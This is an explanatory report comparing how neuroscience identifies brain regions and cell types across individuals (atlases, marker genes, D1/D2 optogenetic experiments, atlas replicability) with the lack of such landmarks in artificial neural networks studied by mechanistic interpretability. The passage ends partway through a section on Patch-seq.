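# Missing anatomical and cell-type landmarks in artificial neural networks

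## What is a landmark in a network of neurons, and what is it for?

Neuroscientists and researchers who study artificial neural networks both try to explain what a large network does by examining its parts, but they differ in how they can find a part again. A neuroscientist who has recorded from inhibitory cells that make the protein parvalbumin in one mouse's cortex can look for the same kind of cell in a second mouse, in the same region and with the same stain. Suppose a programmer studies neuron 512 in the tenth layer of an artificial network, then trains the network again from a different random start. Neuron 512 in the new tenth layer is no more likely than neuron 17 to resemble the old one, because the neurons of a layer can trade places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes.

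A landmark is a mark that lets researchers find the corresponding part again in another individual or network, ideally without first knowing what the part does. Parvalbumin is a landmark for neuroscientists in this sense, but the number 512 is not. How much this matters depends on what people use landmarks for.

### Brains, artificial networks and interpretability

A biological neuron is a cell that receives chemical signals from other neurons across junctions called synapses. When these signals together are strong enough, the neuron fires, passing a brief electrical pulse along to other cells. Some neurons excite the cells they contact and others inhibit them. Neurons also differ in shape, position, the genes they use and the cells they connect to. Researchers can observe most of these differences without knowing what a neuron computes, so the differences can serve as landmarks.

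An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic:

$$a_i = f\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

An artificial neuron multiplies each input $x_j$ by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds up the products and a constant $b_i$, and applies a nonlinear function $f$ to the sum to get its activation $a_i$. A common choice of $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Designers stack neurons in layers, and the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next. In an ordinary layer, every neuron uses the same $f$ and receives the same inputs. Neuron 512 differs from neuron 17 only in the values on its incoming and outgoing connections, and the number 512 is just the row where the computer happens to store those values.

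Those values come from training, which starts with random weights. The training program repeatedly feeds in examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and usually the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed tend to perform about equally well at the task but end up with different weights.

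Nobody assigns functions to individual neurons during training. *Curve Detectors*, a study of the image-classifying network InceptionV1, describes neurons that each respond to curves of one orientation, and respond less as the curve rotates away from it. Together they cover all orientations. The training objective had no term for detecting curves, only for classifying images.

Most current language models are transformers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads carry information from one token's residual stream to another's. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons are artificial neurons as defined by the formula above, and they work on one token at a time. Each head and MLP neuron also has an index within its layer, but a researcher can learn no more from it than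 from a neuron's index in an image classifier.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal computation. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) states the field's question as what algorithm the model implements internally, rather than which inputs or neurons merely correlate with its behavior. Researchers disagree about which parts an answer should mention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists single neurons, features (properties of the input that the network represents), circuits of interacting components, the geometry of activity across many units, and its dynamics over time. One of the paper's examples is a circuit of attention heads that identifies the indirect object of a clause, as a model must do to finish "Anna and Tom had a book, and Tom gave it to" with "Anna".

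Much of this resembles neuroscience. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes the project as "a sort of connectomics in artificial systems" (connectomics is the mapping of a brain's wiring). In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey calls the field "spiritually a branch of neuroscience". He points out that collecting the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron is basically what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with brain cells in 1959, and that disabling part of a model follows the same principle as cooling or burning a piece of brain.

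### Four jobs

A 2016 mouse experiment by Li and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues cite to make a different point, shows how useful a landmark can be. Mice had to hold back a movement for a short delay. During the delay, neurons on both sides of the brain in the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM), a patch of frontal cortex, show activity that predicts the coming movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced ALM on one side, the activity there was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, it had not recovered by the end of the delay. This suggests that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

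To get that far, the experimenters had to return to the same patch on trial after trial, identify it in every mouse, and silence it without silencing everything around it. It also helped to have a reason for looking at ALM at all. That makes four jobs:

- *Address*: finding a part again in the same individual.
- *Correspondence*: finding the matching part in another individual.
- *Access*: acting on that part selectively, for instance by silencing it.
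- *Prior knowledge*: suggesting what the part does before anyone has tested it in this individual.

This division is the report's own and is not standard in either field. It is useful because a landmark can do one of these jobs without doing the others. A neuroscientist with an electrode next to a single cell in a mouse's cortex has an address for that cell as long as the electrode stays put. She has no way to find "the same" cell in another mouse, though she can find the same region or another cell of the same type. Correspondence between the cortices of two mammals is mostly a matter of matching cell types and regions.

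The requirement that a landmark identify a part "without first knowing what the part does" also matters. Suppose a researcher has found a neuron that detects cars in one network and wants its counterpart in another. She picks the neuron in the second network that responds most to pictures of cars. She can then compare where the two neurons sit and which neurons feed them. But she cannot report as a discovery that the counterpart also responds to cars, since that is how she chose it. An experimenter who locates ALM by its position on the brain can discover that it does something unexpected in the next animal.

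### What a frozen network supplies for free

Once a network's weights are frozen after training, every part of it has a permanent address. OpenAI's *Microscope*, a public collection of visualizations, gives each neuron in several much-studied vision models its own link so that researchers can check one another's claims. One such claim is that neuron 4c:447 of InceptionV1 (layer 4c, number 447) detects cars and builds on a wheel detector and a window detector in an earlier layer.

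Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who helped develop this style of research, thinks it has a large advantage over neuroscience. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), he notes that a neuroscientist who reports an interesting cell will soon lose it, because probes have to come out, animals die and neurons change. He adds that colleagues elsewhere could never study that cell directly. By contrast, he and his collaborators share thousands of "footholds" in InceptionV1, neurons they understand fairly well and whose connections they know. When a colleague at another institution posts something he has made with the network's neurons, Olah can recognize by eye which ones he used.

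In an artificial network, researchers can easily record every neuron's response to millions of images without noise, set any neuron to any value, and rewrite single weights. Neuroscientists had nothing comparable until optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen cells on or off, and even that does not let them edit one connection at will.

Addresses and access both have limits. An address is valid for only one set of weights, and OpenAI jokes about the confusion over which of five versions of InceptionV1 a given claim refers to. Further training can also change what is at an address. When researchers at MIT CSAIL retrained a network for a new task, a dog detector turned into a waterfall detector. Having the access to switch a part off does not settle what the part was for. Hu and colleagues cite work in which later components of a language model partly made up for missing attention heads,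 by an amount that varied with the input. They compare this with zebra finches, which stop singing at once when a song area is briefly silenced but recover after permanent damage to the same area. Landmarks would not remove this difficulty, which is the same in brains and in models.

So artificial networks lack correspondence and prior knowledge, rather than address and access. If someone trains InceptionV1 afresh, nothing ensures that neuron 4c:447 will detect cars again, and researchers would have to find each of the thousands of footholds again. Nor can anyone tell a neuron's role from its number. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives "neuron 538 fired a little bit" as an example of a statement that doesn't help even experts.

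Artificial neural networks do have some landmarks. The designer fixes the order of the layers, so layer ten in one training run has an obvious counterpart in layer ten of the next. In vision networks, early layers also tend to hold simpler features than late ones. A researcher therefore knows roughly what to expect from a whole layer, but not which of its neurons does what.

How much this matters depends partly on the size of the network. Olah counts only about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, even on a generous definition of "early", against some 150 million in the human primary visual cortex. The number is so low because this kind of image network applies each neuron, with the same weights, at every position in the picture. A small team can look at a thousand neurons one by one, and could do so again for the next model. Large language models contain millions of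 neurons, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the internals of such models, and probably represent many more features than they have neurons. At that size, starting over with every new model is a serious burden.

### Olah's anatomy

Olah has also proposed that trained networks have something like an anatomy. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), he compares a trained network to an alien organism and interpretability researchers to the first anatomists, who dissected bodies and described what they saw before they had any organizing theory. Some later layers have very distinctive patterns of weights, which he likens to tissues, and he can almost imagine a kind of histology based on how weights look. He likens some components that specialize in particular tasks to brain regions or, stretching further, to organs. Features and circuits would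 be the fine structure, like tiny veins. Comparing several networks would be comparative anatomy, and following one through training would be developmental anatomy.

In Olah's analogy, a "tissue" is closer to a landmark than a "brain region" is. A tissue is a visible pattern in the weights, so in principle a researcher could spot it before knowing what it does. Olah describes brain regions by the tasks they specialize in, so a researcher has to study function first. To help match parts across networks, either would also have to appear in independently trained ones, which researchers would have to test by experiment.

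In the same note, however, Olah states that the same features and circuits form again and again across models. He and his collaborators call this universality, and he compares it to convergent evolution, in which dolphins and bats, for example, each evolved echolocation. The comparison is apt, but it is also a reason for caution, because convergent traits arise separately and are not inherited. Two mice have matching brain regions because they inherited nearly the same program for building a brain. Two networks trained from different seeds share an architecture and a training set, but no program tells a particular neuron what to become. Any finer match between them has to arise anew in each network, and researchers have to look for it.

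He calls the note "speculative and non-rigorous", and says that it focuses more on work he took part in and that he might not stand by it after more thought. He also advises readers to pay careful attention to how neuroscience and interpretability differ.

Researchers use the comparison with neuroscience to decide what to work on. *Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety* describes a debate between those who would apply simple existing techniques to practical problems and those who would first build new tools and theory. People in this debate draw different lessons from neuroscience. Sharkey argues that interpretability inherited its concepts and methods from neuroscience, which he says has not made a huge amount of progress, and he wants new methods. Hu and colleagues argue that neuroscience advanced when researchers broke a broad question, such as how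 the brain recognizes objects, into narrower ones about what cells represent and how other cells read it out. Both treat neuroscience as a precedent, and neuroscientists did much of that work with regions and cell types that they could find again in the next animal.

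## How do anatomy, development and genetic markers organize brain research?

The oldest landmarks in the brain are anatomical locations. In 1909 the German neurologist Korbinian Brodmann divided the cerebral cortex into numbered areas based on the size, density and layering of the cells he saw in stained slices. Most of a mammal's cortex has six layers, whose thickness and make-up vary across the cortex and change abruptly in some places. These differences let Brodmann outline area 17, now known as the primary visual cortex, in different brains without recording from any neurons.

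The layers of the cortex are also landmarks. In sensory cortex, layer 4 receives much of the input from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, while many cells in layer 5 send fibers out of the cortex. A researcher who knows how deep an electrode sits can therefore guess some of the wiring of the cells around it before recording anything.

Researchers can use the same name for a region and still disagree about where its border runs. Many mouse laboratories settle this with the Allen Institute's Common Coordinate Framework, a three-dimensional reference brain. Researchers photograph slices of a mouse's brain, and software stretches the images to fit the reference. Each cell then has three coordinates and a region label that anyone can look up. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in the Comprehensive Tree Shrew Brain Atlas*, write that the framework overcomes the limits of two-dimensional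 atlases and makes it easier to combine findings from different studies.

### Where cells come from

A reference brain is useful only if real brains resemble it, and they do because they share a developmental program. In *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex*, Callaway, Dong and colleagues (2021) describe the brain's basic networks as "largely identical among individuals" before experience customizes them.

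Development also provides landmarks, because researchers can predict much about a neuron's type from where it forms. The inhibitory neurons of the cortex are the standard example. Excitatory cortical neurons form just beneath the growing cortex and move outward into it. Most inhibitory ones form in the ganglionic eminences, swellings on the floor of the embryonic forebrain, and migrate a long way sideways to the cortex. The medial eminence produces most of the cells that will make the marker proteins parvalbumin or somatostatin. The caudal eminence, further back, produces most of those that will make a third marker, VIP. Researchers can tag dividing cells in one eminence of a mouse embryo and look for their descendants in the adult.

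This origin probably helps to explain why some groups of inhibitory neurons are spread across several regions of the adult brain. *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports that most groups of similar neurons concentrate in a single major region. But the inhibitory groups with the marker genes *Pvalb* (for parvalbumin), *Sst* (for somatostatin), *Vip*, *Lamp5* or *Sncg* occur across the cortex, the hippocampus and the olfactory areas. A researcher who relied on location alone would not connect a parvalbumin cell in the hippocampus with one in the visual cortex.

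Cell lineages are much harder to follow in humans, partly because some of the structures where neurons begin largely disappear around birth. UCLA's *From womb to world* describes a team that examined those structures directly. The team analyzed more than 155,000 cell nuclei from nine developing human brains, from mid-pregnancy to seven months after birth, and recorded how each cell regulated its DNA. It could then trace cells of the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures involved in movement and habits, from their starting points to where they settled, and it found that different populations matured on different timelines. Nine brains is a small sample, but researchers cannot breed humans with tagged cells, so a catalogue like this is the nearest substitute.

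### Cells with names

In the millimeter-long worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, biologists can match individual neurons from one animal to another. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, each with a name. John Sulston and colleagues followed the embryo's cell divisions under a microscope and found them nearly the same in every worm, so biologists can identify a cell by its ancestry. John White and colleagues traced the neurons through thousands of electron microscope images and published the wiring diagram in 1986.

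Martin Chalfie and colleagues had already used knowledge of the worm's wiring and cell development to study how it responds to touch. From the wiring they worked out a candidate circuit of six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons (neurons that connect other neurons) and 69 motor neurons. Then they eliminated chosen cells by killing their precursors with a laser, and watched how the worms moved. The response to a touch near the tail, for example, ran through a pair of interneurons called PVC. Any other worm laboratory can find PVC and repeat the test.

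No mammal has a PVC in this sense. The fruit fly is in between, because many of its neurons come as one recognizable cell on each side of the brain, while others come in groups of near-identical cells. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome, or wiring diagram, of the whole brain of one adult female fly, with about 139,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. To make a connectome like this, researchers cut the brain into very thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

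A connectome maps the neurons in one fly's brain, but matching neurons between flies requires data from more than one. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel et al., 2024) compared the FlyWire brain with an earlier partial connectome from another fly. It found a counterpart of similar shape for nearly every neuron in the earlier map, but about a third of the previously proposed cell types could not be reliably identified in the FlyWire brain. Schlegel and colleagues therefore suggested a stricter definition of a cell type as a group of cells that are each more similar to cells in a different brain than to any other cell in the same brain. Applying this definition requires at least two brains.

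Once fly researchers have identified a cell type, they can search image collections for a genetic line in which a cell of that shape glows. They can then use the line to switch the cell on or off in a living fly, which a wiring diagram alone doesn't let them do.

### From marker gene to behavioral test

Nearly every cell in an animal carries the same genes but uses only some of them. Short stretches of DNA called promoters and enhancers control in which cells a gene becomes active. If a gene is active in one cell type and silent in its neighbors, a researcher can borrow its control DNA and make those cells produce something else. In mice the usual procedure has four steps:

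1. Find a marker gene for the cells of interest.
2. Breed mice in which the control DNA of that gene also switches on Cre, an enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA at particular short sequences. Such a strain is a driver line.
3. Inject a harmless virus that carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein. Its designers have written the gene backwards, between sequences that Cre recognizes. Many kinds of cell take up the virus, but only in cells with Cre does the enzyme flip the gene into the readable direction.
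4. Shine light into the brain through an optical fiber and watch what the animal does.

Researchers commonly switch neurons on with channelrhodopsin-2, a protein from an alga. It sits in the cell's membrane and opens under blue light, letting in charged particles that make the neuron fire.

The method is appealing in large part because the driver line and the virus are separate reagents. A laboratory can inject the same line of mice with different viruses to silence the cells, make them glow when they are active, or trace their connections. With *n* driver lines and *m* viruses, researchers can run up to *n* × *m* experiments but need to make only *n* + *m* reagents.

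Driver lines take time to breed, and most species don't have any. A newer method doesn't need them, because it puts an enhancer into the virus next to the gene for the tool. Researchers look for suitable enhancers by measuring which stretches of DNA are accessible in each cell type. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* (2026) describes a set of these viruses for targeting particular types of basal ganglia cells across species.

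### The D1 and D2 neurons

The striatum is the main input structure of the basal ganglia. Most of its neurons are spiny projection neurons, which inhibit the cells they contact. These neurons come in two types, in roughly equal numbers. The two types are mixed together and look much alike, so location and shape are little help in telling them apart during an experiment.

The two main types of projection neuron in the striatum differ in which genes they express and where they project. As *Globus pallidus is not independent from striatal direct pathway neurons* summarizes, one type makes the D1 receptor for the chemical messenger dopamine and projects directly to the output stations of the basal ganglia. The other makes the D2 receptor and projects to an intermediate station, the globus pallidus.

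*The direct and indirect pathways of the basal ganglia* sets out why this wiring should give the two varieties opposite effects. The output stations constantly inhibit the brain areas that produce movement. D1 neurons inhibit the output stations, so there are two inhibitory links in a row and the net effect is to release movement. D2 neurons inhibit the globus pallidus, which inhibits the output stations, so there are three. If each inhibitory link counts as a minus sign:

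$$\text{D1: } (-)(-) = + \qquad\qquad \text{D2: } (-)(-)(-) = -$$

Researchers had used this model for years to explain Parkinson's disease, in which dopamine cells die and movement becomes slow and hard to start. Nobody had tested it directly in a moving animal, because there was no way to activate one cell type without the other.

Kravitz, Freeze and colleagues (2010) did so with the procedure above in *Regulation of parkinsonian motor behaviors by optogenetic control of basal ganglia circuitry*. They injected the same virus, carrying a backward channelrhodopsin gene, into two driver lines, one with Cre in D1 neurons and one with Cre in D2 neurons. They targeted the dorsomedial striatum, the upper inner part of the striatum, where they expected stimulation to have broad effects on movement.

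Before any behavioral test, the team checked that it had reached the right cells. The glowing fibers ran to the output stations in D1 mice and ended in the globus pallidus in D2 mice. Over 90% of the light-sensitive cells carried both Cre and a protein typical of spiny projection neurons, and fewer than 5% of the striatum's interneurons had become light-sensitive. Recordings from one output station in anesthetized mice also fit the signs in the model. Light on the D1 neurons cut firing to about 9% of normal in the eight of ten cells that responded, and light on the D2 neurons raised it to about 162% of normal in the four of eleven that responded.

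Then the mice moved about freely while the researchers shone light into both sides of the striatum ten times, for about 30 seconds each. The nine D1 mice froze less, started walking more often and walked for longer, but no faster. The eight D2 mice froze more often and for much longer, started walking less often and walked more slowly. Control mice, five from each line, received a virus with only the fluorescent tag, and the light had no effect on them. So neither the light itself nor the surgery explains the difference.

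In a final experiment, the team used a toxin to destroy the dopamine supply to the same part of the striatum in ten D1 mice. The mice then moved like animals with Parkinson's disease. Shining light on the D1 neurons restored the mice's movement to what it had been before the toxin.

In the same paper, the team gave drugs that act on D1 or D2 receptors and recorded from neurons it had identified with light. It expected the two types of neuron to respond differently but saw no consistent effect. The receptor genes still worked well as labels for the cells.

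The brain may also never activate thousands of D1 neurons at once by itself. According to the review *Surprises From the Basal Ganglia*, later experiments in mice found D1 and D2 neurons active at the same time, as though they cooperate, unlike a simple accelerator and brake. The effect of D2 neurons may also depend on their location. In *Asymmetric cortical projections to striatal direct and indirect pathways distinctly control actions*, from 2025, stimulating them in the dorsomedial striatum again reduced walking, but stimulating them in the neighboring dorsolateral striatum had no significant effect. The dorsolateral test used only five mice, so it could have missed a modest effect.

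The theory has changed a good deal, but the D1 neurons studied in 2010 and in 2025 are the same kind of cell. Because researchers identify these neurons by a gene, they could revise the "go" theory while still studying the same neurons. Researchers can even use a different marker to find the same kind of cell. The 2025 experiment targeted D2 neurons through another gene those cells express, the one for the A2a receptor.

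### How researchers make a cell atlas

Neuroscientists found markers such as the dopamine receptors one at a time. A cell atlas is an attempt to find all the cell types in a tissue, and markers for each, at once.

The first step is single-cell RNA sequencing. RNA molecules are working copies of the genes a cell is using, so counting them shows which genes are active. *Mapping Cell Atlases at the Single‐Cell Level* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the common droplet method. A machine encloses single cells in tiny droplets, each with a bead that captures the cell's RNA and attaches a DNA barcode to it. The barcodes let RNA from many thousands of cells be sequenced together, and a computer then sorts it by cell. The result is a large table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene.

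Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, grouped cells from the whole adult mouse brain by the genes they use. They cut out pieces of tissue according to the Common Coordinate Framework, sequenced around 7 million cells, and discarded those with poor data. Software then put similar cells together and repeatedly split the groups into smaller ones. Comparing every pair of groups identified 8,460 genes that help tell them apart.

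The next job was to find out which groups, or clusters, are close relatives. The team compared the average gene activity of each pair of clusters, A and B, with the ordinary correlation coefficient:

$$r_{AB} = \frac{\sum_g (a_g-\bar a)(b_g-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_g (a_g-\bar a)^2\,\sum_g (b_g-\bar b)^2}}$$

Here $a_g$ and $b_g$ are the activity of gene $g$ in the two clusters, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages over all the genes compared. A value near 1 means the pattern of gene activity is much the same in both clusters. Genes for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off, separated the clusters best across the whole brain, so the team built its family tree from those genes.

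The finished atlas classifies about 4.0 million cells at four levels, from coarse to fine: 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. Neurons account for 5,205 of the clusters, although Zhang and colleagues estimate that only 46% of the brain's cells are neurons.

Yao and colleagues also tested how well the data supported these labels by holding out a fifth of the cells at a time and using a classifier to predict their labels. The median accuracy was 98% for subclasses and 87% for clusters. Subclasses are therefore safer landmarks than clusters, even before considering whether another laboratory would have drawn the same clusters.

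Sequencing destroys the tissue, so a cell's exact position is lost. To recover it, both teams used MERFISH, a method for counting the RNA of hundreds of genes in an intact slice. Each gene has its own code of light and dark, which a microscope reads over several rounds of imaging. The codes differ enough that one misread round does not turn one gene into another. Yao and colleagues used a panel of 500 genes, and Zhang and colleagues used more than 1,100. In principle, 13 genes could distinguish 5,322 clusters if each gene were either on or off, since $2^{13}$ is 8,192, but real gene activity is graded and noisy, and closely related cells share most of it.

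Zhang and colleagues imaged 245 slices from four mice, containing about 10 million cells, and matched each cell to the most similar cells in the sequencing data. They could assign a subclass with confidence to 83% of the cells that passed their quality checks, and a cluster to 74%. Among these cells they found all 338 subclasses and 5,275 of the 5,322 clusters.

Many subclasses stopped at borders in the reference brain. In the thalamus, for instance, two of them fit exactly inside two neighboring nuclei, or clumps of cells. But the match between gene activity and classical anatomy was not quite independent evidence for these borders. The team used some cell types as landmarks when it fitted its slices to the reference brain, so part of the agreement may come from the fitting.

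The names of most neuronal subclasses combine different types of landmark. For example, "AD Serpinb7 Glut" contains a region (the anterodorsal nucleus of the thalamus), a marker gene and the neurotransmitter the cells use, glutamate. A researcher can learn from the name where to look, which gene might be useful for a driver line, and that the cells are probably excitatory, but not what the cells do for the mouse.

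### From mice to people

A mouse landmark is of limited use to medicine unless people have the same cells. Callaway and colleagues showed that cell types in one region, the primary motor cortex, fit into a single classification across mice, marmosets and humans.

In November 2026 a much larger consortium did this for the basal ganglia. Newsroom America's *NIH-Funded Scientists Map the Brain's Basal Ganglia in Unprecedented Detail* (2026) describes how it sequenced postmortem tissue from human brain donors, then used imaging to place the cells in three dimensions. Infobae's *Crearon el mayor mapa de una región del cerebro que dará pistas* (2026) reports totals of 21 million human cells, 3 million from macaques and 1.5 million from marmosets, in addition to existing mouse data. The researchers identified 61 cell types that humans, macaques and marmosets share.

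Researchers have also used gene activity to find new regions. One team analyzed 1.1 million cells from 19 donors and distinguished six zones of the striatum by their gene activity and mix of cells. Brodmann's method would probably have missed these zones, because they have no sharp anatomical borders and their cells can look alike under a microscope. Still, the zones were consistent across donors. Such landmarks aren't fixed for life, however. In a separate set of 178 donors, the differences in gene activity between striatal zones shrank with age.

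In Cyprus Mail's *Cellular atlas created for the basal ganglia, a key brain region* (2026), Joseph Ecker of the Salk Institute, one of the project's leaders, gave an example of how the atlas can be used. His group is studying a gene involved in Parkinson's disease, and can now look up which types of cell switch it on and which DNA switches are active in those cells. The group can use this prior knowledge to decide which cells to examine first. Ecker expects therapies based on the work to take years.

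### Shared names, shared reagents

A laboratory that sequences cells from mice with a disease can upload the data to MapMyCells, a tool that Yao and colleagues built, and get back the atlas's label for each cell. If a second laboratory does the same for another disease, the two can compare how each disease affected a given subclass, even if they have never been in touch. Without common labels, each laboratory would have its own "cluster 14", and someone would have to work out whether the two clusters were the same kind of cell.

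Technology Networks' *High-Resolution Atlas of the Developing Human Brain Created* describes how a group that included researchers at Johns Hopkins pooled data from nearly 200 published studies, covering more than 30 million cells, to show how the neocortex develops. The group put the combined data online for others to search. Most of the original teams had presumably collected their cells to answer their own questions.

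Labs share reagents in the same way. Karl Deisseroth, a co-author at another institution, supplied the virus that Kravitz and colleagues used. More than a decade later, *Optogenetic Control of Dopamine Receptor 2 Reveals a Novel Aspect* again used mice with Cre in D2 neurons and a virus with a backward gene, this time for a receptor that responds to light instead of dopamine. Readers can compare the two results because both concern D2 neurons of the striatum.

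The US government launched the BRAIN Initiative in 2014, with support from the National Institutes of Health, and the program has paid for atlases as infrastructure. Ordinary research grants would have produced little of this work as a by-product. The program's Cell Census Network produced the 2021 motor cortex atlas and the 2023 mouse atlases. Its successor, the Cell Atlas Network, produced the basal ganglia atlas and aims to finish an atlas of the whole human brain in 2028.

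Much of the effort goes into agreeing on shared standards. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* compares this work to the standards that let genome researchers build on each other's results. It lists common rules for handling tissue, describing donors, processing sequencing data and naming cell types, and a set of anatomical terms for all four species. The Transmitter's *New BRAIN Initiative phase spawns basal ganglia ‘parts’* (2026) presents the naming system and the data infrastructure as the groundwork for an atlas of the whole primate brain.

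The data also need maintenance to stay usable after the papers appear. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) argues for continued funding in two planning documents. NIMH's *BRAIN Initiative* reports eight public archives since 2017, which now hold nearly 14 petabytes. The unit that coordinates the atlases is currently funded through 2027, and NIMH's *Brain Cell Atlas* proposes further support for it. The unit's work would include common software, governance and an agreed list of cell types.

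The tree shrew shows how much depends on this investment. This small mammal's visual system and cortex resemble those of primates more closely than a mouse's do, which should make it attractive for brain research. Its brain has landmarks too, since anatomists have mapped 328 subregions and researchers have begun to sort its cells into types by sequencing. But Ma and colleagues report that researchers lack species-specific reagents and standard toolkits for it, as they do for every animal that isn't an established laboratory model. A neuroscientist repeating the D1 and D2 experiment in tree shrews would probably find the right cells, but would have to build or adapt most of the tools.

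## How reliable are the brain's cell types?

A laboratory can build on another's findings about a cell type only if both mean the same cells. Researchers test for similar consistency in an artificial network by training it twice from different random seeds and checking whether the same parts appear both times. The nearest equivalent for the mouse brain is to compare two cell-type atlases made by different teams.

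Yao and colleagues derived their 5,322 clusters from about 4 million cells, most of them sequenced whole. Langlieb and colleagues sequenced 4.4 million cell nuclei, which contain only part of a cell's RNA, and identified 5,030 clusters. The similar totals don't prove that the clusters match, because the number of clusters depends partly on how long the software keeps splitting them. In the preprint *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain*, French, Suresh and Gillis (2025) checked whether they do.

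### Four genes are rarely enough

Both atlases come with a short list of marker genes for each cluster, typically four. To test a list, French and colleagues averaged the activity of its genes in every cell of the atlas and ranked the cells by the result. They scored the ranking with a statistic called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If $s$ is a cell's score, then, ignoring ties,

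$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{target}} > s_{\text{other}})$$

This is the chance that a random cell from the target cluster ranks above a random cell from outside it. A perfect marker list scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means that cells outside the cluster tend to rank higher.

The average was 0.945 for the whole-cell atlas and 0.926 for the nucleus atlas. These averages are high, but a typical cluster has only about a hundred cells. At 0.945, the average member of a cluster still ranks below 5.5% of the other cells, or 220,000 out of 4 million.

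French and colleagues then compared each cluster only with its closest rival, the wrong cluster that scored highest on the same markers. The average AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.28, so cells from the rival outranked cells from the right cluster almost three times out of four. This is a harsh test, because the rival is the highest scorer among thousands of candidates. Averaging across markers also lets a very high value for one gene make up for the absence of another. Langlieb and colleagues had acknowledged the problem and published further lists that pick out a cluster together with its neighbors, but the comparison left those lists out. Still, only about 6% of clusters in either atlas scored highest on their own markers.

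This matters most when researchers try to target a particular cell type in experiments. A driver line usually relies on a single marker gene, so it tends to reach several related clusters rather than just one of the 5,322.

### Matching the two atlases

To match clusters between atlases, French and colleagues used many more genes. Their program, MetaNeighbor, took the 3,534 genes whose activity varied most and measured how strongly each cell's pattern of activity correlated with the patterns of other cells. It then scored the cells in one atlas by their similarity to the cells of a cluster in the other. If the members of one cluster scored higher than the cells around them, the two clusters got a high AUROC.

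Almost every cluster matched a cluster in the other atlas with an AUROC above 0.95. Again, the score was much lower when the alternatives were similar. For separating the two best candidates in the other atlas, the average was 0.598 with whole-cell clusters as the reference and 0.627 with nucleus clusters, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

In 2,009 cases, a cluster in one atlas and a cluster in the other were each other's best match. These matched clusters make up 38% of the clusters in one atlas and 40% in the other, but they contain half of all the whole cells and three quarters of the nuclei.

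The number of pairs is weak evidence by itself. The team used a version of the score that is the same in both directions. In a table of purely random scores with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, the expected number of entries that are the highest in both their row and their column is

$$\frac{nm}{n+m-1}$$

If the scores were random, a table with 5,322 rows and 5,030 columns would be expected to contain about 2,600 mutual best matches. Real scores are not random, but the calculation shows that many mutual best matches can arise by chance.

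The better evidence comes from information that the matching did not use. In 80.8% of the 2,009 pairs, both clusters had most of their cells in the same region, out of 19 dissected. Among 972 pairs that the team matched by marker genes alone, the figure was 31.6%. These regions are large, so a pair matched only to the right family would often share a region anyway. Distances in imaged brain slices are stronger evidence. The centers of two matched clusters were 0.43 mm apart on average, compared with 0.95 mm for the next-best candidates and 3.12 mm for the marker-based pairs. For the 17,450 genes that the team had kept out of the matching, activity also tended to rise and fall together across the matched clusters.

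When the team compared the atlases with other mouse datasets, 71% of cells from the cerebellum fell into replicable clusters, but only 21% of cells from the hypothalamus did. The cerebellum has huge numbers of one kind of cell, the granule cell, while the hypothalamus has many small populations that are hard to tell apart.

A cluster with no match in the other team's data may still be real, because the two teams sampled some regions unequally and a nucleus lacks some of the RNA that distinguishes whole cells. But French and colleagues suspect that many small clusters result from splitting the data too finely. They agree with John Ngai, the director of the BRAIN Initiative, that each cluster is a hypothesis to test. Yao and colleagues reported 87% accuracy for their clusters, but this did not test those hypotheses, because the held-out cells came from the same data that had defined the clusters.

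### A banana tree

Broad groups of brain cells are much more reliable than finer types. In the primary motor cortex, Callaway and colleagues found about 25 subclasses, 16 of them neuronal, that were very consistent across species and methods. Sequencing also identified 116 finer types in mice, 94 in marmosets and 127 in humans, but the researchers could align these only by merging them into 45 groups. Subclasses of excitatory neurons each had 50 to 450 marker genes, but all three species shared only 5 to 65 of them.

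One explanation is that some of the boundaries between fine types don't exist. Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex* using Patch-seq, which measures several properties of the same cell. A researcher seals a glass pipette onto a neuron in a living slice of brain, injects pulses of current and records how the cell fires. The pipette also fills the cell with a stain that later shows its shape. The researcher then sucks out some of the cell's contents and sequences the RNA.

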